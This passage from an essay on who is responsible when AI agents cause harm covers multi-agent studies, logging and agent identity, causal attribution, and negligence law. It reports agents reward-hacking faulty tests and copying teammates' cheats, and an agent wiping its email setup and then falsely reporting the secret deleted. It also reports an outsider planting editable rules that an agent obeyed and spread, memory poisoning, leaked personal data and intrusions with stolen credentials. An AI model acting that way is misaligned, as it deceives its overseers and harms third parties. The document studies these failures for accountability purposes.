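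Agents also increase the number of contributors to an outcome. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that a single run can combine the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own text and material from tools or other agents. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 framework in the journal *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the gradual loss of moral responsibility that may occur when agents work in sequence.

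A hypothetical purchasing system shows how responsibility might become unclear. One agent writes a specification for new laptops, another chooses a supplier, and a third places the order and sends an employee the total to approve. Because the specification contains an error, the company buys 400 laptops that cannot run its software. The manager who set up the first agent expected the supplier check to catch mistakes. The team behind the second agent assumed the specification was correct. The employee approved the total because it looked plausible. Each had a reason that sounds fair on its own for relying on someone else's step.

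Several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. If two people each fail to check a parachute, both can be fully to blame for the fall. The image of responsibility draining away captures how people feel, but it can mislead about what they deserve. In the purchasing example, whoever connected the three agents without assigning anyone to check the specification made a distinct mistake, and the length of the chain does not reduce it. SmarterArticles also warns of the opposite error, in which the nearest employee gets the blame.

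Tracing causes back through such a chain does not always lead to one person. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a search through many interacting agents might identify a single culprit but will more probably end in a compromise among several. Ordinary people seem more willing to name someone. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants judged the AI's developer to be a strong cause of the outcome despite its distance from the event. When the developer was included, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of one. They were judging causes, not fairness, but the results suggest that a developer will have trouble persuading the public that nobody was responsible.

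### When agents influence one another

Matthias imagined one machine with one operator. Two studies from 2026 looked at groups of agents, where an agent's conduct is shaped partly by other agents.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents in a live laboratory setting for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, an email account and access to a shared chat server, with very few limits on the commands it could run. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus. Twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five further attempts that the agents largely resisted. This method can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. People also initiated most of the agents' actions.

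Several failures involved people other than the agent's owner. One of them obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. An agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then handed over the whole email that contained it. Two agents told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days.

In the case most relevant to shared responsibility, an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that the outsider could keep editing. The agent obeyed rules added later, removed people from the chat server, and shared the rules with a second agent without being asked. Agents' openness to influence from others also helped sometimes. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

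Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault in a case where an outsider wanted an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it eventually wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the email was still on the email provider's server. The paper lists five candidates (the outsider, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software and the model provider) but does not choose among them.

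According to the paper, the outsider kept pressing, was warned that the reset was drastic and confirmed it twice, so she controlled and foresaw the loss of the email setup, but not the false report that followed. Responsibility is harder to assign in another episode, where an agent published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. The paper describes this as an autonomous act. The owner had given the agent the means to publish, and that may be all anyone knowingly contributed.

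In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) isolated the influence of other agents, which case studies cannot do. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

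Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The main results come from several experiments.

| What the agent was working with | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| A team whose record was still empty | 33% |
| A record showing only honest work | 4% |
| A record showing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
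| A record showing a cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |
| A network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| A network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The high rate of cheating in new teams came from an ordinary sentence in their instructions, which said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. Someone who writes such a sentence in a real company is describing a procedure without meaning to permit cheating.

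Agents often copied an accepted cheat even after being told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, though the notice reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). This tendency mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on a second problem.

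Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the figures do not predict how often this happens at work. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

These results support Matthias's second step better than his lift example did. The models were fixed and every agent had the same rule against cheating, yet their conduct changed almost completely depending on what other agents had done. A developer that tested one of the affected models on its own could honestly report that it seldom cheated. A deployer could rely on that report, put 16 copies in a team and get much more cheating, which neither company had foreseen.

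The deployer still controlled the arrangement, because it chose the model, the wording of the instructions and what the agents could see of one another's work. Easy precautions were also available. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after a second. Warnings did much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. Before November 2026, a deployer could plausibly have said that it knew none of this. Now that the results are published, a company that lets its agents learn from one another's accepted work without checking that work is taking a foreseeable risk.

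## Tracing a harm to a decision: logs, agent identity and causal attribution

Judging whether a company took a foreseeable risk requires knowing what its agents did and on whose instructions. That takes a record of each action, a way to trace the action to a person or organisation, and a method for identifying which action caused the harm. Any company can keep good records today. Tracing an agent to its owner works fairly well within a company but badly between companies, and methods for identifying the cause are still unreliable.

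### What to record

An ordinary server log for the hosting company's lost archive might show that an account called "maintenance" deleted a folder at 14:02. That would help an engineer restore the folder, but an investigator could not tell from it whether a colleague, an agent or a thief with the password had used the account.

| Record | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The agent and the particular run | Whether two actions came from the same agent |
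| The person who gave it authority, and the limits | Whether the administrator had allowed it to delete customers' files |
| The model version and settings | Whether the model had changed since the company tested it |
| The standing instructions and the user's request | Whether anyone asked for the deletion or ruled it out |
| Everything the model read during the run | Whether a misleading folder listing or a planted instruction led to the deletion |
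| Each tool call and its result | What the agent did, which may differ from what it reported |
| Any approvals | Who had a chance to refuse |

Companies are most likely to leave the model's inputs out of their logs, because they are bulky and often contain customers' data. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this omission using full records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. An AI tool given the full records found the step at which a run went wrong 30% of the time. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when the description of the system's design and set-up was also removed.

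The relevant input may also be weeks old. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document found in a routine web search could corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour in a later, unrelated session. A log of the later session would contain the harmful act but not its origin, so a company needs to record where each item in an agent's memory came from. It also needs to keep the log where the agent cannot edit it, because an agent with administrator access could accidentally delete the evidence during an ordinary clean-up.

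### How a person can lend an agent limited authority

Many people give an agent access by letting it log in as them. The agent then gets all of the person's permissions, and the system records the agent's actions under the person's name. Delegated credentials identify the agent and the person separately. Suppose an office manager, Priya, wants an agent to buy train tickets on her company's account.

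1. Priya signs in to her company's identity service. The agent is already registered there under its own name and has its own secret key.
2. She approves a limited grant, under which this agent may buy rail tickets until Friday for up to £300.
3. The identity service gives the agent a token, a short digitally signed message that names Priya as the source of the authority, names the agent as the one using it, and lists the limits.
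4. The agent sends the token to the ticket seller with its order, and uses its key to prove that the token is its own. A thief who copied only the token could not use it.
5. The seller's system checks the signature, the expiry date and the limits. It rejects an order for £420.
6. The seller logs both names, the token's serial number, the order and the result. Priya's company logs the grant under the same serial number, so the two records can later be matched.

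If the agent buys a ticket for the wrong day, the company can show, without relying on Priya's memory, that she authorised rail travel up to £300 and that the agent chose the date.

Much of this technology already exists. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which lets a token separately identify a person and whoever is acting on that person's behalf. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending such standards with credentials made for agents.

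A token's limits must be ones a computer can check. A seller can enforce "£300" or "until Friday", but no system can enforce "delete only what nobody needs". The hosting company's agent would have passed every check with a token that allowed it to delete files. The log would prove who gave that permission, which is useful for accountability but would not have saved the archive.

### Where the trail breaks

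The chain of authority gets harder to follow when one agent hands work to another. Priya's agent might ask a hotel-booking agent for a room, and that agent might ask a payment agent to pay for it. If each simply passes on the original token, the hotel can identify Priya and her own agent but not the two agents that did the work. The IETF standard lets a token list the earlier agents in the chain, which helps an investigator afterwards. The list doesn't stop a bad request, because systems that receive the token must base their access decisions only on the person and the current agent.

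Each handover should also reduce the authority. The payment agent needs permission to pay for one room, not to spend whatever is left of Priya's budget. If several companies are involved, they must all describe permissions in the same way. Chu warns that a single compromised agent can spread malicious instructions to other agents that trust it, and every resulting action might carry a valid token.

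A company may be unable to trace an agent that enters its systems without permission. In July, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of an attack and OpenAI's announcement that the agents were its own. Cameron reports in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but could not confirm this from its own logs. Cameron adds that a victim may have to notify customers, insurers and the police before it knows who attacked it, although the right decision can depend on whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test.

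Delegated credentials would have done little to shorten those five days, because they identify an agent that presents its own token, and these agents used stolen credentials. People who run an open-weight model on a private computer also don't have to register it anywhere. In such cases the best evidence is the owner's records of outgoing traffic, but the owner has to check them. If laboratories routinely searched their own traffic whenever another company reported an unexplained intrusion, that would be cheaper than any new identity standard and would have suited this case better.

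### Work on agent identity

In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked companies what information should make up an agent's identity, how an agent should prove that identity and how to manage its keys. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents, so it is an early step rather than a standard. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November talk by co-author Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously.

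SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that a wider NIST programme on agent standards, which began in February, also covers security and how different companies' agents can work together. *Agent Audit Trail*, a 2026 IETF draft, addresses logging. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so this does not show that the organisation supports it. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, published a white paper on agent identity that favoured explicit delegation over letting agents pose as their users.

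Several problems remain open. If Priya cancels her grant after her agent has passed authority to agents at two other companies, those companies may not find out until the tokens expire. It is also unclear what an agent's identity should cover. If the hosting company replaces the model in its clean-up agent or rewrites the standing instructions, the agent may behave completely differently under the same name in the logs. The name is therefore of limited use as evidence unless the log also records which model version and instructions the agent was using.

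### Finding the decisive step

Even a complete log of a long run may leave the cause of a harm unclear. Ordinary programs often stop with an error message at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently and that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

Causal attribution means finding the step that caused a failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the usual definition. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that step is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is left unchanged and the rest is run again. The decisive step is the earliest such error, and the responsible agent is the one that took it.

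Suppose a company owes a supplier €1,000 for 40 lamps at €25 each. A reading agent takes the quantity from the invoice, a pricing agent looks up the price and multiplies it by the quantity, and a payment agent sends the money. The payment agent cannot see the invoice and has to pay the amount the pricing agent gives it. Any overpayment counts as a failure.

In the first run, the reading agent records 400 lamps instead of 40. In the second, it makes the same mistake, and the pricing agent also uses a price of €250, which it would have used for any quantity.

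| Correction | Paid in the first run | Paid in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Quantity only | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Price only | No price error to correct | €10,000 |
| Both | No price error to correct | €1,000 |

The decisive step in the first run is clear, because correcting the quantity produces the right payment. The second run has no decisive step, because each error was enough by itself to cause an overpayment. The supplier of either agent could truthfully say that correcting its own mistake would not have prevented one. A tool that must identify a single cause will therefore give a misleading result, whichever error it selects. The legal test of whether something was a necessary element in a sufficient set of conditions works better here, since each error was sufficient when combined with the ordinary working of the other agents.

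The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. If the question is why the company lost so much, rather than why it overpaid at all, both errors are causes, because correcting either one would have saved €90,000.

Suppose the payment agent in the first run could see the purchase order and had instructions to check the total against it. Under the usual definition, the decisive step is still the reading error, because it came first. Chen and colleagues would choose the missed check, because they consider a run lost only when the component responsible for catching an error fails to do so. Either answer may be enough for an engineer deciding what to repair. For accountability, each answer leaves out a company that matters, because the company that supplied the reader and the company that supplied the payment agent both supplied an agent that did its job badly.

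### How accurate the methods are

The field's first major test was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. AI models read the record of each run and tried to identify both. The best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

Newer models do better at this task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on it directly. *ReCast*, by contrast, is a trained system that identifies the decisive step from patterns in another model's internal activity.

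| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 results | Best AI judges | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs | Five models tested by Zheng and colleagues | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long runs | The same five models | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Who&When, short runs | *ReCast* | Not reported | 45% |
| Who&When, long runs | *ReCast* | Not reported | 33% |
| Chen and colleagues' full records | AI tool that reads the record | 66% | 30% |
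| Chen and colleagues' full records | AI tool that can also re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' scores for long runs are consistent with a test set of 28 cases, so one case would move a score by almost four points. The short runs average nine steps and the long ones 29, while real work can take hundreds.

*ReCast* scored much higher, 91%, on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Each run exactly repeats the beginning of a successful run until one inserted error, so the right answer is known. Jin and colleagues had trained *ReCast* on other runs from the same collection. The result shows that a system can learn to spot planted errors of a familiar kind, but accidents do not usually result from one clear-cut error.

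The tests may account for part of the low accuracy. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three screened experts mark 289 runs independently, and they disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. They often had different ideas of a sensible approach. One might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepted starting with code. The paper concludes that AI judges look worse than they are when a benchmark accepts only one answer. That seems right, but the disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a judgement in a dispute, since a second qualified expert may well name a different step and a different company.

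Someone reading a record can see that an odd message came before a failure, but not whether the failure would have happened anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about cause needs an experiment. The investigator would restore the system to the moment in question, change only the suspected cause and let the run continue.

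Such an experiment can also mislead an investigator, because replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, then restored each one several times. With a 20% chance of tool failure, the restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases but differed from the original run in 20. The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that as well, every copy matched the original. The test used no AI model and the final results never changed, so it shows that this error can occur but not how often it matters.

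### Audita: signed records and graded responsibility

In *Audita*, published in August, Du and Chen (2026) try to solve several of these problems together by combining a log that nobody can secretly alter with a method for dividing causal responsibility among several agents. They designed the system mainly for groups of AI-controlled robots, but it also works on software agents.

Each agent signs every message with its own key, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it means to have. The system seals messages in batches so that any later change is detectable. After a harm, it sets aside messages that fail these checks and rules out those whose effect never happened, such as a payment order that the bank rejected. It then looks for the smallest set of actions that would have prevented the harm if the agents had acted differently, and gives each agent in that set a score:

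ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of actions that have to change together, and |W| is the number of other actions that the investigator has to hold fixed for the change to make a difference. In the second lamp run, both errors have to change and no other action has to be held fixed, so the reading and pricing agents each score ½. In the first run, the reading agent scores 1. If the payment agent also neglected a check that would have stopped the payment, it scores 1 too. The scores need not add up to 1 because they are degrees of causal responsibility, not shares of a total.

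Audita re-runs the events to confirm each cause before reporting it. It also compares each agent's conduct with a list of duties registered in advance. If an agent contributed to the harm without breaching a duty, Audita reports it as involved but not culpable. It reports only the breach when an agent breached a duty without affecting the outcome.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of agents solving school mathematics problems. Each group had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator to combine their answers and a verifier. They measured error as the total gap between the reported scores and the correct ones. The average error was 0.589 for an AI judge, 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.159 for the version of Audita that works without an answer key. On the weakest of three models, the rival method did better than Audita. In at least 95% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator were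 both responsible, so blaming only one agent would almost always have missed another that was responsible.

Du and Chen also built more than a thousand simulated factory incidents, guided by 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita got a perfect score on every type of incident. It blamed no one in the 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, while the AI judges named a culprit every time, even when "none" was an option. Forged messages did not change Audita's verdict, but when Du and Chen removed the signatures, the same forgeries led it to blame an innocent agent in all 450 attempts.

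Audita's perfect score shows that the software applies its theory of causation properly, because Du and Chen worked out the correct answers from that same theory. It doesn't show that a court would agree. The registered duties matter at least as much as the causal analysis. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the list of duties decides many of the verdicts in advance.

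Audita also needs conditions that few companies could meet today. All influence between agents has to pass through the recorded channel, and nobody may steal a key. Exact re-runs require fixed models on the investigator's own equipment, so the proof is only probabilistic for a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers. Each additional candidate cause doubles the computation, and the exact method can handle about eight in one second. On the old Who&When records, which nobody can re-run, a reduced version of Audita did about as well as ordinary AI judges. Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or in a working business.

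### What a log cannot show about a choice

A complete log of the server clean-up would contain the folder listing, followed by the model's request to delete the customer's archive. An investigator who re-ran the model with small changes might find that it does not try to delete the archive when the listing omits the date of last use. That would show that the date influenced the choice, but not why the model gave it so much weight.

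Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can log this reasoning, but it is not always accurate. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Zheng and colleagues found that, for one small model, a simple statistical test of its internal activity located the failing step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. The model contained information about the failure that did not appear in its text, which is what a log records.

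An agent's log also contains little about what people knew. The agents' tool calls in June don't show that OpenAI's on-call staff saw the warning signs and let the run continue. That evidence comes from alerts, staff messages and interviews, and it will often matter more than anything the model wrote in deciding whether a person or company was careless.

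## Liability based on fault: negligence, agency law and criminal intent

Someone who is harmed by another party's AI agent and has no contract to rely on will often have to sue for negligence, which means proving that a person or company was careless. Courts have decided very few such cases. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues from July 2026, sets out how English law would probably treat them. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology. The statement is not law, but according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

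*Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* is a summary of the statement by Whittaker, a member of its expert group. According to the statement, there is no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to AI. Herbosch (2025) likewise argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that agents call for targeted changes to the law of civil wrongs rather than a new system.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose the archive that the hosting company's clean-up agent deleted belonged to a web designer and held the only copies of a photographer's pictures. The photographer has no contract with the hosting company, so she sues it for negligence. She has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation, foreseeable harm and a type of loss the law compensates.

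Courts find a duty of care much more readily when conduct risks injury or property damage than when the only risk is financial. The English statement, as Whittaker summarises it, predicts that a careless user of AI would be liable for foreseeable harm, and that the developer of a narrowly targeted application probably would be too. The developer of a general-purpose model would usually escape liability for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, under the same statement, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people. Both points apply to a general-purpose model sold for use in agents, and it is hard to say which would prevail. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially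 for model developers.

To prove a breach, the photographer must find a careless human decision. If an administrator had deleted the folder without checking whether anyone needed it, the deletion would be the breach. When an agent deletes it, she has to find an earlier mistake, such as granting the agent too much permission or failing to make a backup, and the company holds most of the evidence. Some mistakes are easy to recognise. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its own July incidents on a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet. Lawfare observed that OpenAI's first disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured test environment. OpenAI's later admission that early signals "should have" triggered a response would be more useful to a claimant.

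Causation normally requires showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The photographer can show this, because the agent could not have deleted the folder without permission. Causation is harder to prove when several agents contribute. With the two errors over the lamp invoice, for instance, each agent's supplier could argue that the company would have overpaid anyway. The final version of the English statement covers this problem more fully than the draft. Whittaker reports that courts may ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage, or may relax the test as they did for workers who could not prove which employer's asbestos had made them ill. Herbosch compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped. The English statement nevertheless accepts that "liability gaps"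 may emerge over proving causation, according to the Law Society Gazette.

Liability may also depend on whether an outsider interfered. Whittaker reports that, according to the English statement, an AI system's developer and deployer would usually not be liable when a bad actor misuses it, unless the system was obviously dangerous. Both are likely to be liable when the system acts autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen the harm. The photographer would therefore have a weaker claim if a hidden instruction in a file had led the agent to delete the folder. This disadvantage should shrink as prompt injection becomes better known, because leaving an agent open to a well-known attack can be careless.

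Foreseeability causes less trouble than the philosophical debate suggests. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee that kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp that workmen had left by an open manhole fell in and exploded. The House of Lords allowed his claim because, although nobody could have predicted the explosion, a child burning himself on the lamp was an obvious risk. Similarly, an agent that can delete files creates an obvious risk of lost files. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that such general foresight can establish a duty, but argues that it does not help a court divide fault among a user, a deployer and a developer.

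More negligence claims may fail because of the kind of loss than because the harm was unforeseeable. American courts generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and they have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The photographer could therefore prove carelessness and still lose the case. The gym-goer whom an AI assistant removed from a waiting list suffered no injury or property damage, and the spot on the list was worth too little to justify a lawsuit.

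### The Hand formula applied to an agent's access

American judges and scholars often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping somebody aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless when:

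B < P × L

A precaution rarely removes a risk completely, so it is useful to compare its cost with the expected loss it would prevent. That loss includes harm to strangers as well as to the company and its customers.

Suppose the hosting company runs its clean-up agent 1,000 times a year. One run in 5,000 deletes a folder that somebody needs, and each of these deletions causes an average loss of $40,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1/5,000 × $40,000, or $8,000 a year. The company could keep deleted folders for 30 days, which would prevent 95% of the loss. It could also have a person approve each deletion, which would prevent 90% of the remaining loss. Or it could bar the agent from customers' folders and pay staff to clean them up.

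| Precaution | Cost per year | Loss prevented per year | Careless to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep deleted folders for 30 days | $1,000 | $7,600 | Yes |
| Human approval, with no 30-day copies | $3,000 | $7,200 | Yes |
| Human approval, added to 30-day copies | $3,000 | $360 | No |
| No access to customers' folders | $15,000 | $8,000 | No |

The company should keep the copies, and once it does, the formula no longer requires human approval. But if the customers were hospitals and the average loss were $2 million, approval would prevent another $18,000 in losses a year even with the copies in place, so leaving it out would be careless.

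The company seldom knows P, the probability that the agent will delete a needed folder. Without the copies, human approval is worth its cost if the agent does this more often than once in 12,000 runs. If the company tests the agent 1,000 times and sees no such deletion, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about three in 1,000, which is 36 times the break-even rate. Showing with the same confidence that approval was not worth its cost would take about 36,000 runs without such a deletion. Even then, the result would hold only for similar conditions, since agents can behave very differently in other settings, as Vaid's did alone and in teams.

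Courts rarely do this arithmetic. A jury usually decides what a reasonable person would have done, and some losses, such as a patient's privacy, have no agreed price. The formula is more useful to a deployer before anything goes wrong, because applying it means comparing particular precautions, and a company often cannot justify leaving out the cheap ones.

### Published frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

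The photographer is unlikely to have such figures, but she can show the court advice from recognised bodies, such as IMDA's call for human approval of permanent deletions. An expert witness could explain that advice and testify that similar companies follow it. The hosting company could respond by citing guidance it did follow, or by giving evidence that its 30-day copies achieved the same result more cheaply.

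Voluntary guidance such as NIST's and OWASP's is evidence of the standard of care but does not fix it. In many American states, violating a safety statute can be enough to establish breach of duty, but departing from a guideline is not. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners had fitted radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reject the same defence from an AI laboratory that contained its hacking tests poorly and argued that its competitors did no better.

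Legislators can give a framework more weight. Since 2018 an Ohio statute has given businesses a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework but not the SSDF, and the defence does not cover every kind of harm an agent might cause. A framework also helps only with the risks it addresses. Records showing that the hosting company had checked its code for flaws would be little help in deciding whether the agent should have had access to the archive.

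### Why a company does not answer for an agent as it does for an employee

If a human administrator had carelessly deleted the archive, the photographer would not have to prove that the managers had done anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, also called *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well.

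The rule makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by someone else, and software cannot commit a wrong because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The English statement also concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully. Some duties also cannot be passed to others. Whittaker explains that a hospital trust, for instance, cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming a defect in a developer's AI tool.

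A company that replaces a clerk with an agent may therefore owe less to strangers for the same mistake. If the hosting company took every precaution the Hand formula required, the photographer would recover nothing in negligence, though she would have recovered from the employer of a careless clerk, assuming the law compensates lost data at all.

Companies have had less success arguing that their software is responsible instead of them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found negligent misrepresentation. It awarded the customer about C$812, including interest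 and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only supplied information. Vos (2026), a senior judge who chairs the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, said similarly in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that businesses are likely to be liable under English law if their chatbots harm consumers with false information.

*Mobley v. Workday* uses the word "agent" in its older legal sense, for someone who acts on another's behalf. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let part of the case proceed. It held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. The agent in the ruling is Workday, which can owe duties and pay damages, rather than its software. In May 2025 the court allowed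 the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The theory could reach suppliers whose AI agents make decisions that their customers used to make, although it rests on employment statutes and may not extend to other harms.

California has barred the same excuse by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else shares the fault. The photographer would therefore still have to prove that the hosting company was careless.

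### Proposals to close the gap

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. They describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks, and they want the law to judge the use of these programs by objective standards. Courts already apply such standards to people, as when they hold a careless driver liable for failing to drive as a reasonable person would, whatever the driver was thinking.

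Where a legal rule requires intention, Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They point out that the law sometimes demands proof of an actual state of mind to protect human freedom, for example so that people are not afraid to criticise politicians, but a program has no such freedom to protect.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal can be read in two ways, which could lead to different results for the photographer. A court could ask whether the deletion would have been careless if a person had done it and, if so, hold the company liable as it would for an employee's act. She would probably win. Or the court could ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing, training and supervising the agent. That test is close to ordinary negligence, and she might recover nothing under it. They endorse both kinds of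 liability. Only the first closes the gap, but it would make a company liable for some harm that it had taken reasonable care to prevent.

Other proposals change how the law describes the agent. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws and letting the law place duties on them without making them legal persons. An agent could then breach a duty, which would give courts a basis for applying employer liability. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. People or companies would be responsible for that conduct, and the AI would gain no legal status. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems.

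Yao's framework, published in June 2026, looks at the relationship between the user and the agent at the moment of the harmful step. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together, but relies on existing legal rules for dividing responsibility. A court would use the log to answer four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
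3. Was the act within the agent's declared functions and permissions?
4. Was it a high-risk act, such as an irreversible one or one affecting outsiders, that the agent took without confirmation?

If an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user has not approved, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, who chooses how to do a job and whose client is usually not liable for those methods. Liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent take the risky step without confirmation. If the agent replaces the goal with a new one, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for a personal errand, which the law calls a frolic. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would face strict liability for a defective design. When a person acts on an agent's advice, fault would depend on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and whether the person checked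 the advice.

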